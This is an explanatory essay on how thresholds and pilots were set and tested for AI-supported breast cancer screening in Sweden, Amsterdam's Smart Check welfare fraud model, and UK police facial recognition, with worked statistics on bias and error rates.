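With 82 interval cancers, AI-supported reading would have failed if the margin had been 15 percent. That would have meant only that the trial was too small to rule out a 15 percent increase in interval cancers, not that AI-supported reading was worse than double reading.

Even with the 20 percent margin, MASAI was small for its purpose. If the two ways of reading had been equally good, a trial of this size would have had about a one in four chance of passing. Lång and colleagues expected at least an 80 percent chance, but at the rates the trial observed, AI support would have had to reduce interval cancers by roughly a fifth to reach that. A stricter margin would have protected women better against a worse process, but a trial of this size would then usually have rejected an equally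 good one.

### More cancers found, but which ones?

Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, those found at screening plus interval cancers, that were found at screening. It was 80.5 percent in the AI group (338 of 420) and 73.8 percent in the control group (262 of 355). The difference is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers than the control group.

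If all 76 had been about to surface between screening rounds, the number of interval cancers should have fallen much further. Most of the others would probably have stayed hidden until a later screening or never caused trouble. Finding and treating a cancer that would never have caused trouble is *overdiagnosis*, which harms the patient but still raises the measured sensitivity.

The types of additional cancer found are partly reassuring. Of these cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. None of the additional in situ cancers of the most common type was low-grade, the kind most likely to stay harmless. An expert panel considers the pattern a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive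 grade. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the trial's three main reports did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The next screening round should help settle whether AI only found cancers earlier. If it did, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the same women in that round. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that her team plans to study it.

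The reduction in workload is clearer. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group, and the proportion of cases that went to a consensus meeting hardly changed. The researchers did not measure reading time, so the reduction in hours could be larger or smaller than 44 percent.

### When the software is wrong

The MASAI radiologists dismissed most of the strongest warnings, so they were not simply following the software. Other experiments show that radiologists can be much more compliant. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, they were correct about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 percent among inexperienced readers, 25 percent among moderately experienced ones and 46 percent among the very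 experienced. Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time in these cases. The researchers had planted the errors, and nobody's care depended on the answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a clinic.

Automation bias can also make radiologists miss cancers they would otherwise have found. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They read them first without AI and again at least six weeks later with it. With AI, specificity rose from 67 to 86 percent, but sensitivity fell from 81 to 75 percent. The radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed without AI, but missed 39 they had found without it. When they changed an assessment after seeing the AI's output, they nearly always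 changed it from suspicious to normal.

The artificial mix of cases explains part of this. When the same hospital originally screened these women, its radiologists had a sensitivity of 61 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study's readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more suspicious. The AI, which was calibrated for ordinary screening, then shifted their decisions back toward its own balance of missed cancers and false alarms. An exercise with as many cancers as normal cases can therefore give misleading results about both how radiologists perform and how the AI affects them.

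Lång and colleagues argue that automation bias did no apparent harm in MASAI, because the false positive rate did not rise. That rate measures false alarms, but a low AI score could also falsely reassure a radiologist who would otherwise have caught a cancer. In earlier studies, the same version of Transpara gave a score of 10 to only about 45 percent of interval cancers. In MASAI, a cancer with a lower score would go to a single radiologist who had just seen that score. The interval cancer result is a better check for false reassurance, and it rules out a large overall increase in interval cancers. Low scores could still have led radiologists to miss some cancers if better detection in other cases offset those misses. The team is now running the AI on the control group's mammograms to compare how radiologists read similar images with and without the score.

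Radiologists' reliance on the software may also change over time. Cancer detection was 20 percent higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29 percent higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that practice and growing trust in the software could explain the increase. The change is small enough to be chance. Lång and colleagues warn that if AI proves safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much, so a clinic would need to keep counting interval cancers after the trial ends.

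### Other software, readers and countries

A different product would need its own evidence. Lång and colleagues note that an older generation of computer-aided detection increased false positives and costs so much that its use in screening could not be justified. Even a new version of the same product may behave differently. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared MASAI's version of Transpara with a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent, but the share of interval cancers given the top score barely changed, from 45.0 to 44.5 percent. On this evidence, the update improved the software mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding.

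The MASAI researchers are keeping the trial's mammograms so that they can test later versions of the AI system on them. They can reject a bad update this way without running another trial, but the test covers only the model, and radiologists might respond differently to the new scores.

How a clinic uses the software may matter as much as which software it uses. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI to a single reading raised cancer detection by only 4 to 5 percent compared with double reading. Those studies used other software and mostly introduced it at a later stage, so either difference could explain the small increase.

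MASAI's readers were also unusually experienced. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read mammograms alone in the AI group. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the least experienced readers were the most easily misled. A 2026 study of radiology residents, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, found that when residents changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's output, they did so mainly because they trusted the output more than their own first judgment. A clinic with many junior readers should not assume it will match MASAI's results without testing its own staff.

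Other countries' screening programs differ in ways that affect both errors. Radiologists in the trial recalled about 2 percent of women, whereas a Spanish study cited by Hernström and colleagues recalled more than 6 percent even without AI. Swedish women return after 18 months to two years, and a longer gap gives missed cancers more time to become apparent between screenings. Where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI cannot eliminate a second reading, and the relevant comparison would be with that single reader. The trial also used only one make of mammography machine and did not record participants' race or ethnicity.

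### Decisions since the final result

When the final result came out in January 2026, Lång told Lund University that many Swedish regions had already begun introducing AI-supported screening and that she expected more to follow. The 20 percent margin defined success for the study but did not bind the regions, so it was not a deployment threshold. A region that switches every woman to AI-supported reading no longer has a comparison group, a problem that also arose in Amsterdam's welfare fraud pilot.

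Norway is testing AI in breast cancer screening before deploying it. According to *AIMS Norway*, from the country's public health institute (FHI), radiologists in one randomized trial of Transpara don't see the AI's results until they discuss a suspicious case. That trial aims to enroll about 140,000 women. In a second, planned for about 40,000, radiologists will see the results from the start, as they did in MASAI. Comparing the two could help show whether seeing the results from the start does more good than harm, although the trials also differ in which mammograms get a second reader.

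Ireland's health service said in October 2026 that it was "exploring" AI for breast cancer screening because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers (The Irish Times, *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening*, 2026).

England has chosen a much larger trial. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the £10 million program will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial, called EDITH, had begun recruiting by early December. AI will replace one of the two readers, according to *Britanski zdravstveni servis zvanično uvodi veštačku inteligenciju u dijagnostici raka dojke* (2026), from the Serbian broadcaster RTS. MASAI instead kept two radiologists for the riskiest mammograms and gave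 them the software's help. English women also wait three years between screenings, so the Swedish result could not have settled the question for England even if MASAI had passed by a wide margin.

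## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: a pilot that ended in refusal

For a few months in 2023, Amsterdam tested Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), an algorithm that selected welfare applications for investigation, on live applications. The pilot had no comparison group, unlike the Swedish screening trial, in which half of the women had the standard double reading. The city could not show that the algorithm did not discriminate, and it abandoned the project.

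The city had reasons to be careful. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by the journalism organization Lighthouse Reports and two partners, describes an algorithm that the Dutch government used to look for fraud in child care benefits. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that little evidence exists on how public-sector AI behaves inside the organizations that use it. Amsterdam's model is an exception because the city gave Lighthouse Reports the code and ran the journalists' tests on its own data.

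### How Smart Check selected applications

Before the pilot, a caseworker read each new application and sent the suspicious ones to the city's enforcement department. Investigators there can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes, sometimes without notice. Applicants may wait longer for their money during an investigation. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

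The city wanted Smart Check to take over caseworkers' initial selection of applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model as an explainable boosting machine, a type that lets staff see how it arrived at a score. It used 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them such as postal codes. The model labeled an application worth investigating if it scored above the operating threshold of 0.56.

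A flagged application was not rejected automatically. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee first checked whether the application needed an investigation. If so, a second employee investigated, and a third, from the income department, decided on the benefit. Staff handling unflagged applications could still refer them to enforcement. The city also wrote work instructions and trained employees to guard against automation bias.

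### Goals without numbers

The city set four aims in its internal documents: to investigate fewer applicants, to reject a higher share of those investigated, to avoid bias and to do better than caseworkers. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists similar goals for the pilot, plus transparency. According to the Algorithm Register, the city would determine after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents.

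None of these goals included a numerical threshold, such as how many fewer investigations would have been enough or how large a gap between men and women would have ended the project. The city did forecast that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million annually, but it did not commit to dropping the model if the savings were smaller.

The closest thing to a deployment threshold was the developers' understanding that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the model's discriminatory bias. But officials had not settled how sure they needed to be that the bias was gone. In October 2023, after the pilot, the city's audit office urged the executive to discuss with the council how much certainty to seek when excluding bias from algorithms. The executive accepted the advice in its reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie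 op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), and planned the discussion for the first half of 2024. By then the alderman responsible for Smart Check had stopped it.

### Training and the pre-pilot

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients. Employees had decided in each case whether the investigation was warranted, and the city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. If employees had been too quick to find fault with applicants from one ethnic group, the model could learn to do the same.

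The city then ran the model on applications from April 26, 2021 to March 28, 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This "pre-pilot" resembled a hospital's silent trial. It tested for false flags better than for missed cases, because the investigators concentrated on flagged applications.

The first model was biased against migrants and men. It was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) warns that bias often arises when a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check used neither but was still biased, presumably because some of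 its 15 features correlate with nationality and gender.

The developers also tested the existing process for bias, which agencies rarely do. Caseworkers had the opposite bias to the first model's, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

Whether a model treats two groups equally depends on what the tester counts. Lighthouse Reports worked out four measures for the first model.

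| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (*false positive share*) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (*false discovery rate*) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (*false positive rate*) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the false discovery rate. Flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong, so someone who looked only at that measure would conclude that the model favored non-Dutch applicants.

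The city chose to equalize the false positive share. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups, and it thought the false discovery rate was too narrowly about the efficiency of the predictions. The choice has consequences that follow from two identities:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate

false positive share = share with nothing to investigate × false positive rate.

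If two groups have the same false positive share, their false discovery rates must differ when the model flags a larger proportion of one group. Their false positive rates must also differ when a larger proportion of one group has nothing to investigate.

The second identity matters most to an innocent applicant. The figures in the table imply that about 53 percent of Dutch applicants and 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants had submitted applications with nothing to investigate. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch 13.7 percent, the burden on the two groups would have been equal. But a non-Dutch applicant with a correct application would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for a Dutch one. The city would have had to equalize the false positive rate to give innocent applicants the same protection whatever their nationality.

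The change just described would also have narrowed the gap in false positive rates from 18 points to 8, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. A model cannot equalize all of these measures at once when groups differ in the share of people who have something to investigate, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. All four measures also take the investigators' labels as correct. If investigators judged foreigners' applications more harshly, some of the "correct" flags were mistakes, and none of the measures would reveal it.

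### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened any link the model had learned between non-Western nationality and a faulty application.

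On the data at hand, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. However, the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, and so did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, because the developers had corrected only for nationality. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and researcher who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could still hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postal codes. There are too many such combinations to correct for them all, and most contain too few applicants to test.

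In internal tests, the reweighted model was also 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. The Algorithm Register entry describes the pilot as still running, but already states as fact that the model selects applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The Toronto hospital that repaired its kidney model ran a second silent trial on new patients before relying on it. Amsterdam moved to a pilot in which a flag from the model could lead to a real investigation.

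### The live pilot

Sources differ on the pilot's dates, but all place it between April and August 2023. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, it led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the share that proved justified barely changed.

The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than those without, a difference the city had not checked for.

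Nobody has a firm explanation for the reversal. The reweighting may have overcorrected when the model was used on ordinary applications, which differ from those in the training data. Employees' habits could also have affected the result, because a flag counted as wrong when an employee judged that the application needed no investigation. The new pattern matches the one the city had found among its caseworkers.

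The 22 percent gap could also be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men (80) and 12.2 percent of the women (about 98). The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio would run from 8 percent fewer wrong flags for women to 61 percent more, so a model that treated men and women alike could easily produce such a gap. The actual interval depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged, but a pilot of this size could detect only large differences.

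### Why the operating threshold was too low

The increase in investigations is easier to explain. The developers trained the model on investigations, which employees generally open when something already looks wrong, and then used it on everyone who applied. More than half of the training cases were labeled "worth investigating", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the people they screened.

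Scores from such a model are too high for ordinary applicants. Elkan's correction for a changed base rate gives a rough estimate of the error. If half of the training cases and 7 percent of live applications are worth investigating, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a probability of about 9 percent. The threshold would have had to be about 0.94 to flag only applications with at least a 56 percent chance of being worth investigating. The true base rate may be lower than 7 percent, because more than half of the investigations found nothing. At a base rate of 3 percent, the same score of 0.56 corresponds to a probability of only about 4 percent.

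For Dutch applicants, the first model flagged about 44 percent of the cases worth investigating and 26 percent of the rest. At these rates, if 70 of 1,000 live applications were worth investigating, the model would flag 31 correctly and 240 wrongly. Enforcement staff would receive 271 applications instead of the roughly 70 that caseworkers would have sent, and only 11 percent of the flags would be right.

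The pilot cannot have gone as badly as the two calculations suggest, since the share of justified investigations hardly changed. Neither calculation allows for the fact that ordinary applications probably look less suspicious than those in the training data and so get lower scores. But the pilot's error was in the same direction as in the calculations. Lighthouse Reports found many more false positives relative to missed cases in the pilot than before and concluded that the threshold was too low.

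It adds that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. But a new threshold can also change the balance between groups, so the city would have had to retest the model. The city could probably have found the fault earlier by running the reweighted model silently on a few hundred new applications and counting the flags.

### Two accounts of the same pilot

Openresearch.amsterdam reports that in the city's final evaluation the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* instead describes the model as biased and no more effective than the caseworkers.

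The two accounts cannot both be right if they count the same thing. Suppose caseworkers open 100 investigations and 45 are justified, leaving 55 needless ones. If Smart Check opens 130 and 46 percent are justified, about 70 are needless. The number of false positives has risen even though their proportion has fallen slightly. The pilot's goal was to lower the proportion, so the city may mean the proportion where its page refers to the number. The two counts may also come from different stages, since an employee could dismiss a flag before a full investigation began.

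Lighthouse Reports' account deserves more weight than the city's page because it rests on counts of right and wrong flags in the pilot, while the page gives no figures and is mainly about citizen participation. But privacy law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests and returned totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

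Comparing Smart Check's selections with the caseworkers' would have settled much of this, but Lighthouse Reports explains that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. The article it wrote with its partners seems to contradict this, because it describes a human reviewing the same application at the same time. The two accounts could both be true, since according to the Algorithm Register an employee did review the flagged applications, but only after the model had labeled them. Such a review cannot show which applications a caseworker working alone would have picked.

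Any comparison with caseworkers therefore had to use their results from an earlier period, when the applicants and workloads may have been different. Neither account gives the share of flags that the first reviewer dismissed, so it is also unclear how much of the result was due to the model rather than the staff. An unhelpful model, or a good model whose reviewers accepted its flags too readily, could have produced more investigations with the same success rate.

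The city could have compared the model with caseworkers with little extra effort. It could have sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers in the usual way, much as Dane County used the last digit of the case number. Or a caseworker could have recorded a judgment on every application before seeing the model's label. Finding the cases that both the model and the caseworkers missed would have been harder, because the city would have had to investigate a random sample of people whom nobody suspected.

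### Success of testing or a project that should not have begun

Alderman Rutger Groot Wassink announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, he stopped it because the city could not meet "with certainty" the condition about preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed on April 17, 2024. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

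No pilot could have met that condition as worded, since a sample always leaves some doubt. A usable version would have set a margin, as the Swedish researchers did for interval cancers. For example, the city could have required the data to rule out a difference of more than 20 percent between men and women in either direction. If the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of each group, the city would have needed about 11,000 applications for an 80 percent chance of passing, seven times as many as it had.

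Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, but he wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. At the pilot's pace, a year would have been too short for the model to pass a test this strict. He had valued the project because the city was prepared to find out that it did not work. On this view the pilot succeeded, since it exposed faults that the earlier tests had missed and the city stopped before the model had screened more than 1,600 people.

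The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, had called for an end to the project in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot. The council argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. In response, the city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. De Zwart reached a similar conclusion to the council's in November 2023, telling the city that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk.

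These objections do not depend on the pilot's results, because a test can show whether a model selects applications better than caseworkers but not whether a city should score all its welfare applicants. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, complained that the council had heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of development. If the council had debated that question first, it might have saved the money, or at least told the developers how much bias it would accept.

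Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objects to the refusal for a different reason. Stopping the pilot sent applications back to caseworkers whose selection the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. He calls it "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminates but doesn't think that justifies the algorithm. The two positions are compatible. The city was right not to adopt a system that it could not show to be better, but its evidence of caseworker bias was a reason to change how caseworkers work. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but, by mid-2025, had postponed it several times.

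Bodaar has ruled out another attempt to use AI to judge welfare applicants. Amnesty International wants a ban on government risk-profiling algorithms and wants agencies to stop using them before any ban takes effect (Van Trigt, 2026). The Amsterdam executive had called a ban on algorithms undesirable and unnecessary in its 2023 letter. It argued that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than an employee and that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect.

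## Police facial recognition in the UK: who sets the match threshold

Smart Check's operating threshold was too low, and Amsterdam ended the project without trying a higher one. British police did try a higher threshold for their national face search in autumn 2024. The search produced far fewer leads, and they went back to the old setting the next month.

A face search starts with a *probe image*, a picture of someone the police want to identify. Software compares it with every photograph in a reference database and gives each pair a similarity score. It returns the photographs that score above the operating threshold, and an officer decides whether any of them shows the same person. In a *retrospective* search, the probe might come from CCTV footage of a burglary. In *live* facial recognition, every face that passes a camera becomes a probe, which the software compares with a *watchlist*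 of people the police are looking for.

Testers use two measures of accuracy. The *true positive identification rate* (TPIR), a form of sensitivity, is how often a search for someone in the database returns the right person. The *false positive identification rate* (FPIR) is how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns a match anyway. Specificity is 100 percent minus the FPIR.

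The FPIR depends on the size of the database, because every photograph is another chance of a wrong match. If f is the probability that a photograph of somebody else scores above the threshold, and the database holds N photographs, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N,

which is close to N × f when the result is small. Ten times as many photographs therefore produce about ten times as many false matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives an example. With 180,000 photographs, the software raised a false alert for about 1 in 570 passing faces. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, expects 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 photographs and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800. The TPIR barely changes, so officers who lengthen a watchlist get more false alerts even if nobody touches the threshold.

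### The Police National Database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and forces run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software behind these searches, made by Cognitec. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) to search a test database of about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by gender and ethnicity.

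The table converts the false positive rates into wrong returns per 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database.

| Threshold | Right person returned | Wrong returns: white | Wrong returns: Asian | Wrong returns: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 4 | 400 | 550 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 240 | 1,860 | 2,370 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 1,160 | 4,370 | 5,100 |

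At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rates were 0.04 percent for white subjects, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects. Black women had the highest rate, at 9.9 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for Black men and 0.1 percent for white women. The figure for white subjects is imprecise because it seems to come from a single volunteer, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between the groups.

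These numbers compare groups but do not predict the results of real searches. The real database is about a hundred times as large as the test one, so a search is more likely to return the wrong people at any given threshold. It also contains a different mix of people. Blurred CCTV images may score lower than the volunteers' clear photographs.

A wrong match harms the person whose custody photograph is returned, because they may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be wrongly returned if probe images had the same demographic mix as arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be the top wrong match in 9 percent of the searches that returned anyone, though they account for 1 percent of the arrests used in the calculation. White men would be the top wrong match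 in 29 percent of those searches, though they account for 69 percent of the arrests.

### Four weeks at a higher threshold

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier review by the same laboratory. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, then ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the change the following month.

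The council lowered an operating threshold, but it had no published deployment threshold, such as a maximum gap between groups, that would have required it to keep the higher setting or stop using the software. The public learned of the reversal more than a year later, from documents the journalists obtained. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

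The police may have lost few useful leads when the share of searches returning a candidate fell from 56 to 14 percent. Suppose the council raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 and real searches behaved like those in the test. At 0.90 there would be almost no wrong returns, so nearly all of the 14 percent would be correct, and the person would have been in the database in about 15 percent of searches. At 0.80, then, about 15 of every hundred searches would have returned the right person and 41 would have returned only wrong candidates. The higher threshold would therefore have removed about one correct match per hundred searches.

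But real probe images are often poor, and a correct match from a poor image may score well below 0.90. If so, many of the lost returns could have been real leads, and the forces' complaint would have been reasonable. The police could have checked by running a few hundred searches at both settings and recording which returns led to a confirmed identification. They could also have tried a setting in between, such as 0.85. On the test photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed about nine in ten wrong returns for Black subjects and lowered the rate of correct returns by 1.6 percentage points.

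The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting, the test found the right person in over 99 percent of searches. In the table, a rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

### Whether the officer's check works

The Home Office's main defense is that the software makes no decisions. A trained user compares the returned photographs with the probe image, and an investigating officer reviews any match and looks for other evidence. The results are intelligence that can suggest a line of inquiry, not evidence against anyone.

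If the officer's check works well, the software can return many wrong candidates and do little harm. A low threshold might then be the right choice, because an officer can reject a wrong candidate but cannot recover a right one that the software never showed. The laboratory tested only the model, and its report puts the operator's decision outside the scope of the evaluation. The Home Office published no error rate for the officers.

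Even if officers check matches well, the bias may remain. If they reject 95 percent of wrong candidates from every group, wrong returns per 10,000 searches fall from 550 to about 28 for Black subjects and from four to 0.2 for white subjects, but the ratio between the groups stays the same. To reduce the ratio, officers would have to be better at spotting wrong matches of Black and Asian people than of white people, and the Home Office has offered no evidence that they are.

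*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that whether people catch a false match depends on the algorithm and its security configuration. A force that changes its software or settings would therefore need to test again how well its officers catch false matches.

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Guardian, some investigators did not know that the results were only intelligence. Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results. Users also submitted blurred images and images with several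 faces. The inspectors found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office had bought a replacement, which it said could run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and planned operational tests for early 2026.

An inspection can find bad practice, but it does not measure how often officers accept a wrong match. A tester could measure this by slipping searches with known answers into officers' ordinary work and counting the wrong candidates they accept, by ethnic group. Counting wrongful arrests is not enough, because forces had reported none from these database searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake. Early in 2026, journalists reported that police had arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after retrospective facial recognition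 software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

### Live cameras in Essex

Essex Police began regular live deployments in August 2024. Cameras on marked vans scan a street, and if a face matches one on the watchlist, an operator compares the two images before officers approach the person. A senior officer approves each deployment and sets its match threshold. Essex Police (2026) tells that officer to choose a value at which testing has found no bias, but allows a lower one if the officer gives written reasons.

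Essex Police chose its software partly because of US test results that the supplier provided. Jennings (2026) explains in *Equality impact assessment* that no national standard or mandatory test existed at the time. An earlier assessment by the force named a threshold of "0.6 or above" as fair to all groups. That figure came from a test of a different company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so the figure did not apply to the force's own system. The force used a threshold of 55 on a scale of 1 to 100.

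To limit harm, Essex has adopted a figure from the College of Policing, which issues professional guidance to forces. The College suggests that false alerts should stay below 1 in 1,000 faces in most operations. By February 2026, Jennings had counted 2.59 million faces, 350 correct alerts and four false ones, so the force was far inside the limit. But the limit is so loose that it would have allowed about 2,600 false alerts over the same period, and 88 percent of all alerts could then have been wrong.

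Such a system would resemble the one used in six Metropolitan Police trials. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that independent researchers who observed the trials found only 8 of 42 matches were correct. With 34 false matches, that system would meet today's limit if its cameras had scanned more than 34,000 faces.

The limit also sets no minimum for how many wanted people the system finds, so a system that never raised an alert would pass. The force's records don't show how many people on the watchlist walked past without triggering an alert, so a tester has to send known people past the cameras to measure this.

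### Half in Chelmsford, nine in ten on video

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested the system for Essex Police by having 188 actors walk past the facial recognition vans during a live deployment in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system correctly identified about half of the people on the watchlist. Biometric Update gives the exact figure as 50.7 percent. The National Physical Laboratory found that Corsight's software identified 89 percent at the same threshold.

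| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 actors | 401 actors, extras and police cadets |
| Setting | Live deployment in Chelmsford, around early 2025 | Replayed video of five deployments in London and Cardiff, summer 2022 |
| Software | Corsight, as Essex was using it | Corsight Apollo 4 |
| Threshold | 55 | 55 |
| Correctly identified | 50.7% | 89.3% |

The laboratory tested the Corsight software on saved video of volunteers walking through real crowds on Oxford Street, in Piccadilly Circus and on Queen Street in Cardiff. Each volunteer made about ten passes, and staff scanned a barcode on the volunteer's badge to log each one. The laboratory counted a pass as a miss even when the software had not detected a face.

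The threshold cannot explain the gap between the studies, because both used the same one. The laboratory's watchlist of 180,000 was far longer than the 1,900 to 2,600 that Essex usually uses, but length hardly affects how many people the software identifies, and a longer list would if anything make the task harder. With 188 people, chance could move the Cambridge result by only about 7 points in either direction, and the gap is nearly 39. A different mix of participants could not explain the gap either, because every combination of ethnicity and gender in the laboratory's test scored between 86 and 94 percent.

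Location matters more than demographic group. The identification rate ranged from 84 to 93 percent across the five days of video, a larger and statistically clearer difference than the one between demographic groups. All five days were bright and sunny, and the cameras were different from those on the Essex vans. Poorer light or a worse camera angle in Chelmsford could have lowered the rate well below 84 percent.

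The photographs on the watchlist could also have affected the results. The laboratory used custody-style pictures taken on the same day as the video, with even lighting and the person facing the camera. A wanted person's photograph may be years old. The organizers also told the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, though real passers-by often do.

The supplier also altered the software after the Cambridge study to reduce the differences between groups. Essex Police has not said whether the laboratory tested the software before or after those changes, so some of the gap between the two tests' results may reflect a real improvement.

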